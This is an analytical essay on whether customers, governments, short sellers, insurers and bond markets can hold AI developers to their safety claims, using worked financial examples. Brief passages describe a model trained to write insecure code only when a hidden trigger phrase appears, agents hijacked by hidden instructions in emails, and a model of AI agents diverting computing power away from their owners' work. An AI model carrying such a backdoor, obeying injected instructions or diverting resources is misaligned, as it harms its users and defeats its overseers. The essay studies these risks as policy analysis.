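A November 20, 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees gives better evidence of what buyers put first. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), the report found that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customize. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

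A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own computers, so its customers' data need not go to a developer in China or anywhere else. It can test the model as often as it likes, train it further on its own records, and keep a version that works for as long as it wants. In those respects it can check more than a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic, who rents access to a model that the developer can change or retire. Open-weight models also make it easier to change suppliers, since several cloud companies can host the same one.

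A customer that has a model's weights can still miss dangers in it. A developer could train a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appears, and a customer who didn't know the phrase would probably not find the flaw by testing. Nobody can yet determine everything a model will do by inspecting its weights. A customer that runs the model itself also usually can't get compensation from the developer, because open-weight licences typically disclaim all liability.

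The House chairs were arguing for American alternatives, and the companies they describe may have tested the Chinese models and concluded correctly that the risk to their own business was small. A company whose coding tool depends on a Chinese model bears the cost of replacing that model. The country as a whole may become vulnerable if thousands of tools depend on Chinese models, but no single company has a reason to pay much to prevent that. The buyers' choices therefore show that these models work well for them, but are little evidence of whether the wider security warnings are right.

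### Which safety claims customers can discipline

A customer can hold a developer to a claim if the customer can tell when the claim is false and would pay for a product that did better.

| Claim | Can the customer notice if it is false? | Would the customer pay for better? |
|---|---|---|
| The model performs the customer's task accurately | Yes, with a good trial | Yes |
| The service is almost always available | Yes, from its own logs | Yes |
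| The developer keeps customer data private | Sometimes, usually after a leak | Yes |
| The agent resists hidden instructions in emails and web pages | Partly, by hiring attackers | Yes, if the agent controls money or secrets |
| The model won't help anyone make a weapon | Rarely | Hardly at all |
| The developer can control its own models internally | No | Hardly at all |

Privacy is harder to check than accuracy or uptime, but customers have won better terms on it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers not to train on their data by default. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, customers could claim lost profits if the company broke its duties on security or confidentiality, but normally not if a model gave a wrong answer. The twelve-month cap still applied unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or acted wilfully, so a serious leak could cost a customer far more than it recovered.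 But OpenAI could also lose other customers if the leak became public.

Defenses against hidden instructions are the most promising case for the public. A bank wants them because a malicious email might make its agent send money to a thief. The same defenses make it harder for the thief to use the bank's agent against somebody else. The bank therefore protects other people without intending to, but it only spends until more spending stops reducing its own losses.

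Customers could also reward a developer for weak safeguards. If a safeguard against biological weapons blocks one in 200 of a drug company's legitimate questions, the company will notice the refusals and may move to a more permissive model. It will probably never learn of the one user in a million with harmful intent whom the safeguard stopped. A developer that responds only to customers' complaints would therefore tend to weaken the safeguard.

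### Governments and cloud companies

Very large buyers can demand tests and terms that a bank can't. On April 30, 2026, the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, approved a US government version of OpenAI's business agreement. In that version, OpenAI dropped the customer's duty to cover claims against the company and replaced arbitration with the government's own procedure for contract disputes. It also agreed to refund unused fees if it discontinues a service.

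It kept the twelve-month cap for most losses, with exceptions that include injury or death caused by its negligence, and still refused to guarantee accurate answers. Some of the changes probably reflect federal law more than bargaining power, since agencies generally can't promise to pay unlimited future claims. One of the world's largest customers received much the same terms as everyone else on the developer's financial responsibility for its model's reliability.

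Governments still have a reason to care about harm to strangers, because they represent those people and often pay for disasters. They can refuse to buy a model that poses a risk to the public, even if it works well for the agency that wants it. For example, the House chairs proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments could write effective private safety standards into their purchasing rules. However, an ordinary purchasing office won't do this unprompted, because harm to the public, such as a cyberattack on a hospital, doesn't affect its budget or deadlines.

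Cloud companies have more technical knowledge than most governments, and they resell models to thousands of businesses, so they could lose many customers over one bad model. But Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI, so they also profit when the public trusts those developers. Their promises to customers are also narrow. Google Cloud publishes a list of the AI services its intellectual property indemnity covers, and the only foundation models on it are Google's own. The list omits Anthropic's Claude, which Google also sells access to.

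## Short sellers

Unlike a cloud company that owns part of a developer, a short seller gains when investors lose trust in that developer. Suppose a fund borrows 1,000 of a developer's shares and sells them at $100 each, for $100,000. Six months later the price is $80, so the fund buys 1,000 shares for $80,000, returns them to the lender and keeps the $20,000 difference. If the lender charges a fee of 4% a year, six months of borrowing costs about $2,000, which leaves a profit of about $18,000.

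If the price rises to $150 instead, the fund loses $50,000 plus the fee. At $300 it loses $200,000, twice what it received for the shares. An ordinary buyer can't lose more than the purchase price, but a short seller's potential losses are unlimited because a share price has no ceiling. The fund's broker also asks for more collateral as the price rises, and if the fund can't provide it, the broker buys the shares back at the fund's expense. A fund that is right about a company can therefore run out of money before other investors agree. When many short sellers are forced to buy back shares at once, their purchases push the price up further, which traders call a short squeeze.

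Borrowing shares is expensive when few are available, as often happens after a company first sells shares to the public. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, listed in March 2025. Its shares then rose 287%, short sellers had paper losses of $1.6 billion, and borrowing the shares cost more than 150% a year, according to AllMind AI's *CoreWeave shares surge amid short sellers' pain*. At that rate, the fund in the example would pay $75,000 for six months and lose money despite correctly predicting a 20% fall.

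### Profiting from a published report

Activist short sellers sell a company's shares short and then publish their research, rather than waiting for other investors to notice the problem. If a fund shorts 1,000 shares at $100 and the price drops 10% on the day it publishes, it can buy them back at $90 and make $10,000, less about $11 for borrowing them. It makes the same amount whether the research is right, exaggerated or invented, as long as enough investors believe it for a day. Exaggeration costs the fund money only if it still holds the position when the price recovers.

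A short-selling fund that wants to publish again has a reason to be accurate. Suppose it publishes five reports a year, takes a $10 million position each time, and usually lowers the share price by 10%. It makes $5 million a year before costs. If one false report earns it $1 million but damages its reputation so much that later reports lower prices by only 3%, its income falls to $1.5 million a year.

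That reasoning doesn't apply to an author who can change names. In *Short and Distort* (2020), the law professor Joshua Mitts examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks on medium-sized and large companies, published from 2010 to 2017. Share prices typically fell and then recovered sharply, and he estimated the total mispricing at more than $20 billion. A recovery doesn't prove that a particular report was false, since investors may overreact to a true one, but one would expect this pattern if many of the authors were exaggerating.

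Lawsuits slowly punish some short sellers who publish false reports. In July 2018 a pseudonymous author wrote that Farmland Partners, an American company that owns farms, was at risk of insolvency, and its shares fell 39% in a day. The company sued, and in 2021 the author admitted that key statements had been wrong and agreed to pay the company more than he had made by betting against its shares. Investors who had sold in the panic got nothing from the settlement. Lawsuits also threaten short sellers whose reports are accurate, because defending against a suit can cost millions.

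Short sellers can manipulate prices without publishing anything. *The Long and Short of It* (Blocher, Engelberg and Reed, 2010) presents evidence that short sellers push down the prices of heavily shorted stocks at the end of the year, when funds calculate their annual results.

### How often short sellers are right

Short sellers are, on average, informed about the stocks they short. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2007), in *Which Shorts Are Informed?*, used New York Stock Exchange order data from 2000 to 2004 and found that, after adjusting for risk, heavily shorted stocks did 1.16% worse than lightly shorted ones over the next 20 trading days.

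In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, Karpoff and Lou (2010) studied companies that had misrepresented their accounts. They tracked short interest, the number of shares that investors have sold short and not yet bought back. It rose steadily above its normal level over the 19 months before the public learned of the misconduct, and it rose most in the severe cases. Where there was more short selling, misconduct came to light faster and false earnings inflated the share price less.

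This shows that short sellers often suspect guilty companies, but not that the companies they suspect are usually guilty. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 companies are misreporting, and short sellers target 40% of those and 10% of the honest ones. They will target 20 guilty companies and 95 honest ones, so only about 17% of their targets are guilty. Because most companies don't commit fraud, high short interest is a reason to look closer at a company but a poor basis for concluding that it is guilty.

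An experiment gives better evidence that short selling changes how companies behave. From 2005 to 2007 the SEC exempted an arbitrarily chosen third of the companies in the Russell 3000 index from some restrictions on short sales. According to *Short Selling and Earnings Management*, managers at those companies made smaller discretionary adjustments to their earnings during the program, and the adjustments returned to their earlier size when it ended. Frauds that had started before the program were also more likely to be discovered at those companies.

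Short sellers are only one of many groups that uncover fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported fraud cases at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. In a 2007 version of the study, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with uncovering 19% of the cases, industry regulators with 16% and the media with 14%. No group accounted for more than 20%, so short sellers uncovered at most that share. Their contribution is hard to measure, though, because they sometimes work through others. The short seller Jim Chanos, for instance, drew a *Fortune* reporter's attention to Enron's accounts before the company collapsed in 2001.

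Dyck and colleagues explained the pattern partly by access to information, which puts short sellers at a particular disadvantage with AI developers. An engineer may know that a developer's monitoring doesn't work, but a fund that trades on a leak from that engineer risks prosecution for insider trading. The fund therefore mostly has to build its case from public records and its own tests.

All these studies concern financial misconduct or share prices. Public companies publish quarterly accounts under common rules, so short sellers can compare the accounts and courts have a standard to apply. Claims that a product is safe rarely come with comparable data or a standard for judging them.

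### Muddy Waters and St. Jude Medical

The best precedent for a short seller checking a technical safety claim is Muddy Waters' bet against St. Jude Medical, a maker of heart implants. MedSec, a security firm that specializes in health care, assessed pacemakers and implantable defibrillators from the major manufacturers and found St. Jude the most vulnerable. It then contacted Muddy Waters, according to the short seller's report, which Hedge Fund Alpha reprinted. MedSec's pay depended partly on how well the trade did, and it did not warn St. Jude.

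The weak point was Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that collects data from a patient's implant and sends it to the doctor. MedSec didn't need the company's cooperation, because second-hand transmitters sold on eBay for about $35. Muddy Waters described two kinds of attack through the transmitter, one that made the implant malfunction and one that drained its battery.

Muddy Waters published its report on August 25, 2016, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It called for a recall and saw a "strong possibility" that St. Jude would lose almost half its revenue for about two years, according to Security Ledger's *The Big Short* (2016). Pressman (2016) reported in *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say* that the shares fell by as much as 10% that day, but they closed only 5% down, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Muddy Waters Report* (2016). Newmarker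 (2016) wrote in *St. Jude, Activist Investor Lock Horns Over Cybersecurity Report* that the shares lost another 3% the next day before the exchange halted trading for a statement from St. Jude, and then recovered that day's loss.

St. Jude denied the claims. Its chief technology officer told reporters that a video of a supposed attack showed "a security feature, not a flaw", because the pacemaker had put itself into a safe mode, according to Healthcare Dive. Researchers at the University of Michigan reproduced the error messages that Muddy Waters had presented as signs of a crash, using a working device that wasn't connected to a heart. They concluded that Muddy Waters hadn't proved the implants were insecure, but they didn't conclude that the implants were secure.

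On September 7 St. Jude sued both firms, alleging that they had spread false information to lower its share price (Reuters' *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016)). The defendants hired another security firm, Bishop Fox, which brought in outside experts to repeat the tests. Lincoln Daily News reported that Bishop Fox concluded in October that the claims were "by and large, accurate". Bishop Fox was working for one side of the lawsuit, but its team carried out attacks on the implants from about ten feet away. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a member of the team, later described the work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*.

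The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settled most of the technical dispute. In January 2017 it confirmed that an attacker could use the transmitter to change an implant's commands, run down its battery or deliver inappropriate shocks, and St. Jude released a fix. In April the FDA sent a warning letter to the company's new owner, Abbott Laboratories. An assessment St. Jude commissioned in 2014 had identified a universal unlock code in some implants as a hazard, and St. Jude hadn't dealt with it properly. In August Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States for a software update, although nobody had reported an attack on a patient. Patients could get the update without surgery.

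Muddy Waters was therefore largely right about the flaws, though some of its first evidence was weak. But it overestimated the financial damage. St. Jude did not lose half its revenue, and Abbott completed the $25 billion takeover that the two companies had agreed to in April 2016. According to MPO, the deal closed in early January 2017, a few days before the FDA confirmed the finding, so investors could no longer short St. Jude shares when the confirmation came.

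The takeover also makes the price a poor measure of how seriously investors took the warning. Abbott had agreed to pay a set mixture of cash and its own shares for each St. Jude share. As long as investors expected the deal to close, they had little reason to sell for much less than that, even if they believed the research.

A short seller who breaks an AI model's safeguards would probably face the same objections that St. Jude's defenders raised. One security executive told Politico that singling out St. Jude was unfair because about 80% of device makers probably had similar problems. Investors already know that AI safeguards fail, so a fund that defeated one chatbot's filters would have to show that rival chatbots held up better. The fund would also have a harder time getting its findings confirmed than in the St. Jude case, where the FDA had authority over the implants and could compel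 the manufacturer to respond. No American regulator has comparable powers over AI models in general.

### What short sellers allege about AI companies

Four short-selling firms, Kerrisdale Capital, Wolfpack Research, NINGI Research and Hindenburg Research, published well-known attacks on companies that presented themselves as AI businesses.

| Company | Short seller and date | Main allegations | What they concern |
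|---|---|---|---|
| C3.ai, business software | Kerrisdale, April 2023 | Aggressive accounting flattered its results, especially on work for one large customer | Accounts and customers |
| Innodata, data preparation | Wolfpack, February 2024 | Low-paid workers abroad did much of what it marketed as AI | Whether the product was AI |
| Oddity, online cosmetics | NINGI, May 2024 | Its AI was little more than a questionnaire, and misleading tactics raised repeat sales | Whether the product was AI, and customers |
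| iLearningEngines, training software | Hindenburg, August 2024 | Most of its reported revenue came through a partner with undisclosed ties to it | Accounts and customers |

The companies disputed the allegations. iLearningEngines lost more than half its market value in a day and filed for bankruptcy in December 2024. Innodata's shares fell by about a third but were several times higher within a year, as large technology companies paid it to prepare training data. Wolfpack may have been right about how much of Innodata's work people did by hand, but investors valued the work anyway, and a fund that had kept its short position would have lost heavily.

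A more recent target was AMD, which makes AI chips. On November 19, 2026, the short seller Hunterbrook Media alleged that AMD's firmware had turned up at companies on a US blacklist, and AMD's shares closed down more than 7%, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic was supposed to save the AI trade. What went wrong?* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.25% the same day, so the allegation accounts for perhaps five percentage points of AMD's drop. AMD said it complies with US law. The dispute is about export controls, not the safety of the chips or the models running on them.

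No short seller appears to have published a report whose main claim was that an AI model was unsafe. The nearest equivalent may be Hindenburg's October 2024 report on Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. Hindenburg accused Roblox of exposing children to sexual predators, but it also accused the company of inflating its user numbers, the kind of claim that investors are used to pricing.

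Until 2026, short sellers also had almost no AI developers to bet against. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private, so funds couldn't borrow their shares to sell short. A fund could short a company that owned part of a developer, but that was a very diluted bet. If a company worth $2 trillion holds a $100 billion stake in a developer, and the developer loses a fifth of its value, the owner loses only 1% of its own.

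### SpaceX and Anthropic on the stock market

SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, went public in June 2026 at $135 a share. The price reached $225.64 before falling to $115.26 on July 22. By July 21, investors had borrowed about 360 million shares, or 56% of the free float (the shares available for the public to trade), according to data from the company Ortex in Reuters' *Short sellers notch US$15.5 billion profit as SpaceX shares slide* (2026). The short sellers' $15.5 billion was a paper profit, equal to about $43 per borrowed share.

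Reuters attributed the bets against SpaceX to its very high valuation and investors' concern about AI spending that relied on debt. It did not mention the safety of xAI's models, although Grok had caused an international scandal in January by producing sexualized images of real people. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, warned that firms that kept a large short position in the company had a "very low" chance of survival.

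The shares soon rose by nearly 35%, and short interest fell from 34% to 11%, according to Terzo (2026) in *Are SpaceX Shares at the Beginning of a Trillion-Dollar Short Squeeze?*, published in August. A 35% rise from the July low would take the price to about $156 and wipe out most of the short sellers' paper profit. In July, the 360 million borrowed shares made up 56% of a free float of about 640 million. Terzo's starting figure of 34% is lower, perhaps because it comes from a different date or counts something different. The fall to 11% doesn't necessarily mean that two-thirds of the short sellers gave up. If early investors had then become free to sell another 640 million shares, the same 360 million borrowed shares would have made up only 28% of the float.

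Anthropic followed on November 19, selling its shares at $83. Tangermann (2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*) called it the first company devoted entirely to AI to go public, though the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong in January. The shares first traded at $111.50 and ended the day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days after the listing, they fell below $83 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They then rose 34% in the week to December 2 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*). A fund that sold $10 million of the shares short at the start of that week would have been down $3.4 million by the end.

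A trader can believe everything Anthropic publishes about safety and still bet against its stock, expecting the price to fall when the IPO lockup ends and employees and early investors are allowed to sell. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) warned that billions of shares would become eligible for sale at that point. An Investing.com headline, *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears*, points to growing bets against the company. American exchanges publish official short interest only twice a month and after a delay, so the first count to include Anthropic was not due until the second week of December.

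An early sign of pessimism about Anthropic appeared in exchange-traded funds that multiply the daily rise or fall of a single share. FitzGerald (2026), in *The "Jensen Effect"*, reported that funds betting against Anthropic were drawing more interest than those betting on it. Eric Balchunas, a Bloomberg analyst, said he had never seen this with a single company. He wondered, without much confidence, whether the cause was Jensen Huang's return as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, which had lifted other technology shares but not Anthropic's.

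These funds are also a bad way to bet on a slow-moving risk. If Anthropic's shares rise 10% one day and fall 10% the next, a fund that doubles the daily move gains 20% and then loses 20%, ending 4% down (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96). A fund that doubles the daily move in the opposite direction loses 20% and then gains 20%, and also ends 4% down. A buyer who correctly predicts that a developer will have a serious accident within two years could lose most of their money to such swings before the accident happens.

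### Why a true safety finding may not pay

A short seller profits from the difference between what it knows and what other investors already assume. If an event would cut a company's value by a given share, a new finding about its probability justifies this fall in the price:

Fall = (new probability − probability already in the price) × share of value lost

Suppose a fund's testers discover a weakness that has a 10% chance of causing an accident in the next year, and the accident would cut the developer's value by 20%. If investors had thought the accident impossible, the share price should fall by 2% (0.10 × 20%). If they had already allowed for a 5% chance, it should fall by 1%. Anthropic has told investors in its prospectus that AI could be catastrophic, so a fund that only repeated this warning should not expect the price to fall.

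A 2% fall would earn a short seller $200,000 on a $10 million position. If the testing cost $500,000, the fund would need a $25 million position to break even, before borrowing fees. It would also need some luck, because ordinary news can easily outweigh a 2% move. On the morning of November 24, Anthropic's shares were down 11% without any new safety finding.

The fund could keep its findings to itself and wait for the accident. It would then have a 10% chance of making $2 million, an average gain of $200,000, but borrowing $10 million of shares for a year at 4% would cost $400,000. On average it would lose $200,000, even if its estimate of the risk were exactly right. It would also have no reason to warn anyone while it waited.

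These examples also assume that the accident would hurt the developer. Suppose criminals use a model to attack hospitals, causing $10 billion of damage, and a court makes the developer pay $2 billion. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is 0.2% of its value, so a 10% chance of having to pay it justifies a 0.02% fall in the share price. Other costs, such as lost customers or new regulation, could be much larger, but the fund would be estimating those costs rather than the harm to patients. A developer that breaks its own safety framework also faces a small direct penalty under California's SB 53, at most $1 million per violation.

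Revealing some dangerous abilities might raise the developer's share price. If a fund showed that a model could break into corporate networks far better than its developer had claimed, some investors would worry about lawsuits, and others would conclude that the developer was ahead of its rivals. The fund would have to guess which group would trade more.

A short seller has the most to gain from a safety finding that threatens revenue soon and that others can verify quickly. If a fund could show a 60% chance that regulators would force a developer to withdraw a product that accounts for 30% of the company's value, its share price should fall by 18%. Muddy Waters was hoping for this kind of fall when it predicted that a pacemaker manufacturer would face a recall and two years of lost sales. AI developers can often fix a weakness much faster than a pacemaker manufacturer. If a developer blocks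 a published attack within a day, customers may keep paying even if a slightly different attack still works.

Short sellers are therefore more likely to challenge a false statement about revenue than one about safeguards, so their silence about a developer's safeguards is weak evidence that the safeguards work. They have the least reason to investigate the worst outcomes, because nobody can collect on a bet that pays out only after the financial system has collapsed.

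## Catastrophes larger than anyone's capital

Insurers have a milder version of the short seller's problem whenever a disaster costs more than they can pay. If a catastrophe has probability p and causes a loss L, and the insurer has capital K, then:

Expected harm = p × L

Insurer's expected loss = p × min(L, K)

Here min(L, K) is the smaller of L and K. Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $2 billion in capital. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $2 million. If the true chance is 1%, the expected harm is $9 billion higher, but the insurer's expected loss is only $18 million higher.

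The insurer would therefore gain at most $18 million a year, on average, from bringing the chance back down to 0.1%. If the precautions cost $100 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to pay for them, even though they would prevent expected harm worth 90 times their cost. It could demand that the developer pay, but a developer with a choice of insurers might go elsewhere.

The premium could still carry some information about the tail risk. To break even on a $2 billion policy, the insurer needs $2 million a year to cover a 0.1% annual chance of a full payout and $20 million to cover a 1% chance, so it has some reason to tell the two apart. But it would charge the same whether the disaster would do $2 billion or $2 trillion in damage, because the policy pays at most $2 billion. Smaller claims can also make the tail risk hard to detect in the premium. If they average $40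 million a year, doubling the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2% raises total expected claims by less than 5%, and an ordinary surcharge for uncertainty could easily be larger than that.

A developer's shareholders have much more to lose than its insurer, but their potential loss is limited too. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that caused a disaster of that size could pay at most a sixteenth of the cost, and probably far less, because its value would collapse when the news broke.

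### Bets that nobody can collect

Investors as a group have far more money than insurers, but market prices may still not reflect how likely they think the worst outcomes are. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) points out that investors presumably place no value on payouts that arrive after human extinction. Someone who believes that extinction is 10% likely this year should still pay nothing for a contract that pays $1 million if it happens.

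For the same reason, extinction risk cancels out when the prices of two assets are compared. A share and a bond are both worthless if nobody is alive to spend the money, so a higher chance of extinction lowers both prices in the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi show that the ratio between the prices of any two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on what investors expect in the cases where money still has value.

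Interest rates might be more revealing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI either to cause extinction or to make everyone much richer. People who expect to be dead have less reason to save. People who expect to be rich also have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. In both cases borrowers have to offer more to attract lenders. In the simplest textbook version, the real interest rate is roughly

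r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If growth jumps to 30%, the level that Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, the rate is 31%. If growth stays at 2% but extinction has a 10% chance each year, the rate is 13%.

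Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found similar results with forecasters' inflation expectations in 89 countries. When they first published the argument, in January 2023, real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly wrong.

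Markets could stay wrong about extinction risk for a long time because investors make little money by correcting them. A fund that expects extinction in ten years can bet that bond prices will fall, but it profits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. If they never do, the fund loses money every year until extinction.

Economists have also challenged the prediction itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If it brings new medical treatments, for example, people might save more to afford them. People who can't tell whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may also save more as a precaution.

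The safe interest rate also depends on who gets the gains from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which AI that automates most work raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, the gains go to people who own risky assets, and the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to be poorer.

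Andrews and Farboodi studied bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Under the theory, yields should have risen if the releases had persuaded investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer.

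In their simplest model, an average release lowered either expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. The second reading is hard to believe. If all 30 releases had that effect and nothing reversed it, the chance would have fallen by about three percentage points, so investors would have had to put it at 3% a year or more at the start, which doesn't fit the low real rates of early 2023.

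Other explanations don't require a change in expected disasters. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* suggests that good news about AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, which would lower yields. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't settle which explanation is right. Judging by the yields, investors do seem to take AI seriously. But an "extreme outcome" in the model could be either extinction or limitless abundance, so even a large rise in rates would not show which one investors expected, let alone whether a particular developer's safeguards work.

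A disaster that the economy survives creates a different problem for investors. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026) models AI agents that may divert computing power from the work their owners want. In the model, diversion across the economy raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. Investors allow for that loss in what they pay for AI capacity, so they have a reason to estimate its probability. But each investor treats that probability as fixed and has almost no reason to reduce it. Suppose 1,000 equal firms together create a 1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss that they would share equally. If one firm eliminated its contribution, expected harm would fall by $10 million a year, but its owners would gain only $10,000 of that.

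### Mandatory insurance

Most proposals to give someone a larger stake start with insurance. Weil would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, because a company has little reason to insure against damages it could never pay. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent, and the insurers would assess the models. A new frontier training run, a release of a model's weights or an unexpected ability would trigger a new assessment. Insurers would then have a stake in losses that private capital can cover, up to the policy limit.

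For larger losses, Weil would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. After a $1 trillion catastrophe, though, the insurer would already have lost its $2 billion, so suing it over the assessment would recover nothing. The catastrophe also wouldn't prove that the insurer had been dishonest, since events with a 0.1% chance sometimes happen. The threat of liability is more useful before a catastrophe, while the insurer still has money. A regulator with access to its files could then penalize it for publishing an estimate of 0.1% when its own staff had calculated 1%.

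Weil also proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of an incident, and each incident has a 1% chance of escaping containment and causing $1 trillion of damage. The yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, as before. If a court charged the developer $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion) for each contained incident, the developer's expected payments would be about $1 billion a year, nearly the full expected harm. This would restore the financial stake in losses above the insurer's limit, because the developer would pay before a catastrophe, when a large company could still afford it.

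The difficulty is that the award depends on the court's estimate of the 1% chance of escalation. A court that put the chance at 0.1% would award $1 billion, and one that put it at 10% would award $100 billion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that such estimates would vary wildly, that the awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and that developers might get a better return from spending on good lawyers than on safety. Some catastrophes may also happen without an earlier near miss that a court could punish.

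In his later article on insurance, Trout compares two ways of designing a mandate.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Catastrophic risks | Insurers may exclude them | Insurers must cover named risks, such as biological weapons and the collapse of critical infrastructure |
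| In-house insurers (captives) | Allowed | Barred |
| Likely result | Insurers compete on price and wait for claims | One specialist insurer studies the risk in advance |

He expects the broad version to achieve little. Insurers would charge too little to win customers and collect data, the largest AI companies would insure themselves, and policies would still exclude catastrophes.

The narrow version is limited by how much cover insurers will sell. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Much of that price would compensate the insurer for scarce capital and uncertainty.

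Trout proposes encouraging the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threatening them with a compulsory pool of commercial insurers if they refuse. In a mutual of five equal members, a $2 billion claim against one would cost the other four $400 million each, so members would have a reason to inspect their rivals' safeguards. They would also have the expertise to do it. Trout suggests that members could occasionally lend the mutual their engineers, an idea he takes from programs in the nuclear industry. But AI developers guard their research from one another, and five members who all wanted to move faster could agree on lenient rules.

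Negligence law could strengthen that temptation. Courts often judge whether a company was careful by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so an insurer of the whole industry can reduce its claims by keeping standards low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

Trout's mandate would still leave others to bear $998 billion of a $1 trillion loss. He argues that a higher limit would add little, because insurers and developers probably won't take much more care once the potential damage is large enough. That may be true of basic precautions, but the insurer in the earlier example had no reason to spend $100 million to prevent $9 billion of expected harm. If it had held $20 billion in capital, prevention would have saved it an average of $180 million a year, enough to justify the spending.

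### Sharing the bill

A larger stake requires more capital. Trout and colleagues describe how the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of an American nuclear accident. Commercial insurers cover roughly the first $500 million. The owners of all the country's reactors then share costs of up to about $13 billion, whichever reactor had the accident. The government is the backstop beyond that.

Weil suggests similar shared liability for AI, with every frontier developer paying part of the damages for a catastrophe that any one of them causes. This would increase the total victims could recover and give each developer a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful. But the developers' assets would probably shrink just when they were needed to pay victims. Investors would likely sell their shares in every AI company after a catastrophe at one of them, so five companies worth a combined $1 trillion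 that morning might be able to raise far less by evening. Reactor owners are less exposed to this problem because people still need their electricity after an accident at another plant.

Catastrophe bonds avoid this problem by collecting the money in advance. Investors put, say, $100 million into a trust and receive interest above the safe rate. If a defined disaster happens, the trust pays the insurer and the investors lose their money. If the extra interest is 5% a year, they break even on average when the yearly chance of the disaster is about 5%. Since investors usually want a profit, they probably believe the chance is lower.

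Such bonds would restore a public price and guarantee that the money existed. But bonds of this kind provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market, and Trout and colleagues doubt that investors know enough about frontier models to price the bonds without the audits that an insurer would need anyway. Their price would also not reflect the risk of extinction, because an investor who ignored that risk would still collect the extra interest in every future where anyone survived to spend it.

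Governments can cover larger losses than any of these parties. After September 11, Congress created a program that shares the cost of terrorism claims, with a cap of $100 billion a year. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a staged federal backstop for AI catastrophes, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. A backstop mainly restores compensation for victims. By limiting insurers' losses, it can also make them willing to sell cover, but it does not give them a stake in losses above their own layer.

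A government backstop can also weaken the developer's incentive to take care. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. But they point out that taxpayers already bear much of this risk, because no government can credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. In return for formally promising to cover losses, the government could demand fees and security measures. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of a model's biological-weapons and cyberattack capabilities, which would be better evidence than any private evaluator could produce.

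### Paying for the risk in advance

The government set the fee for its nuclear guarantee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed amount, so an owner could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely. In his 2024 paper, Trout proposes charging AI developers for each large training run, at a price that depends on the estimated risk.

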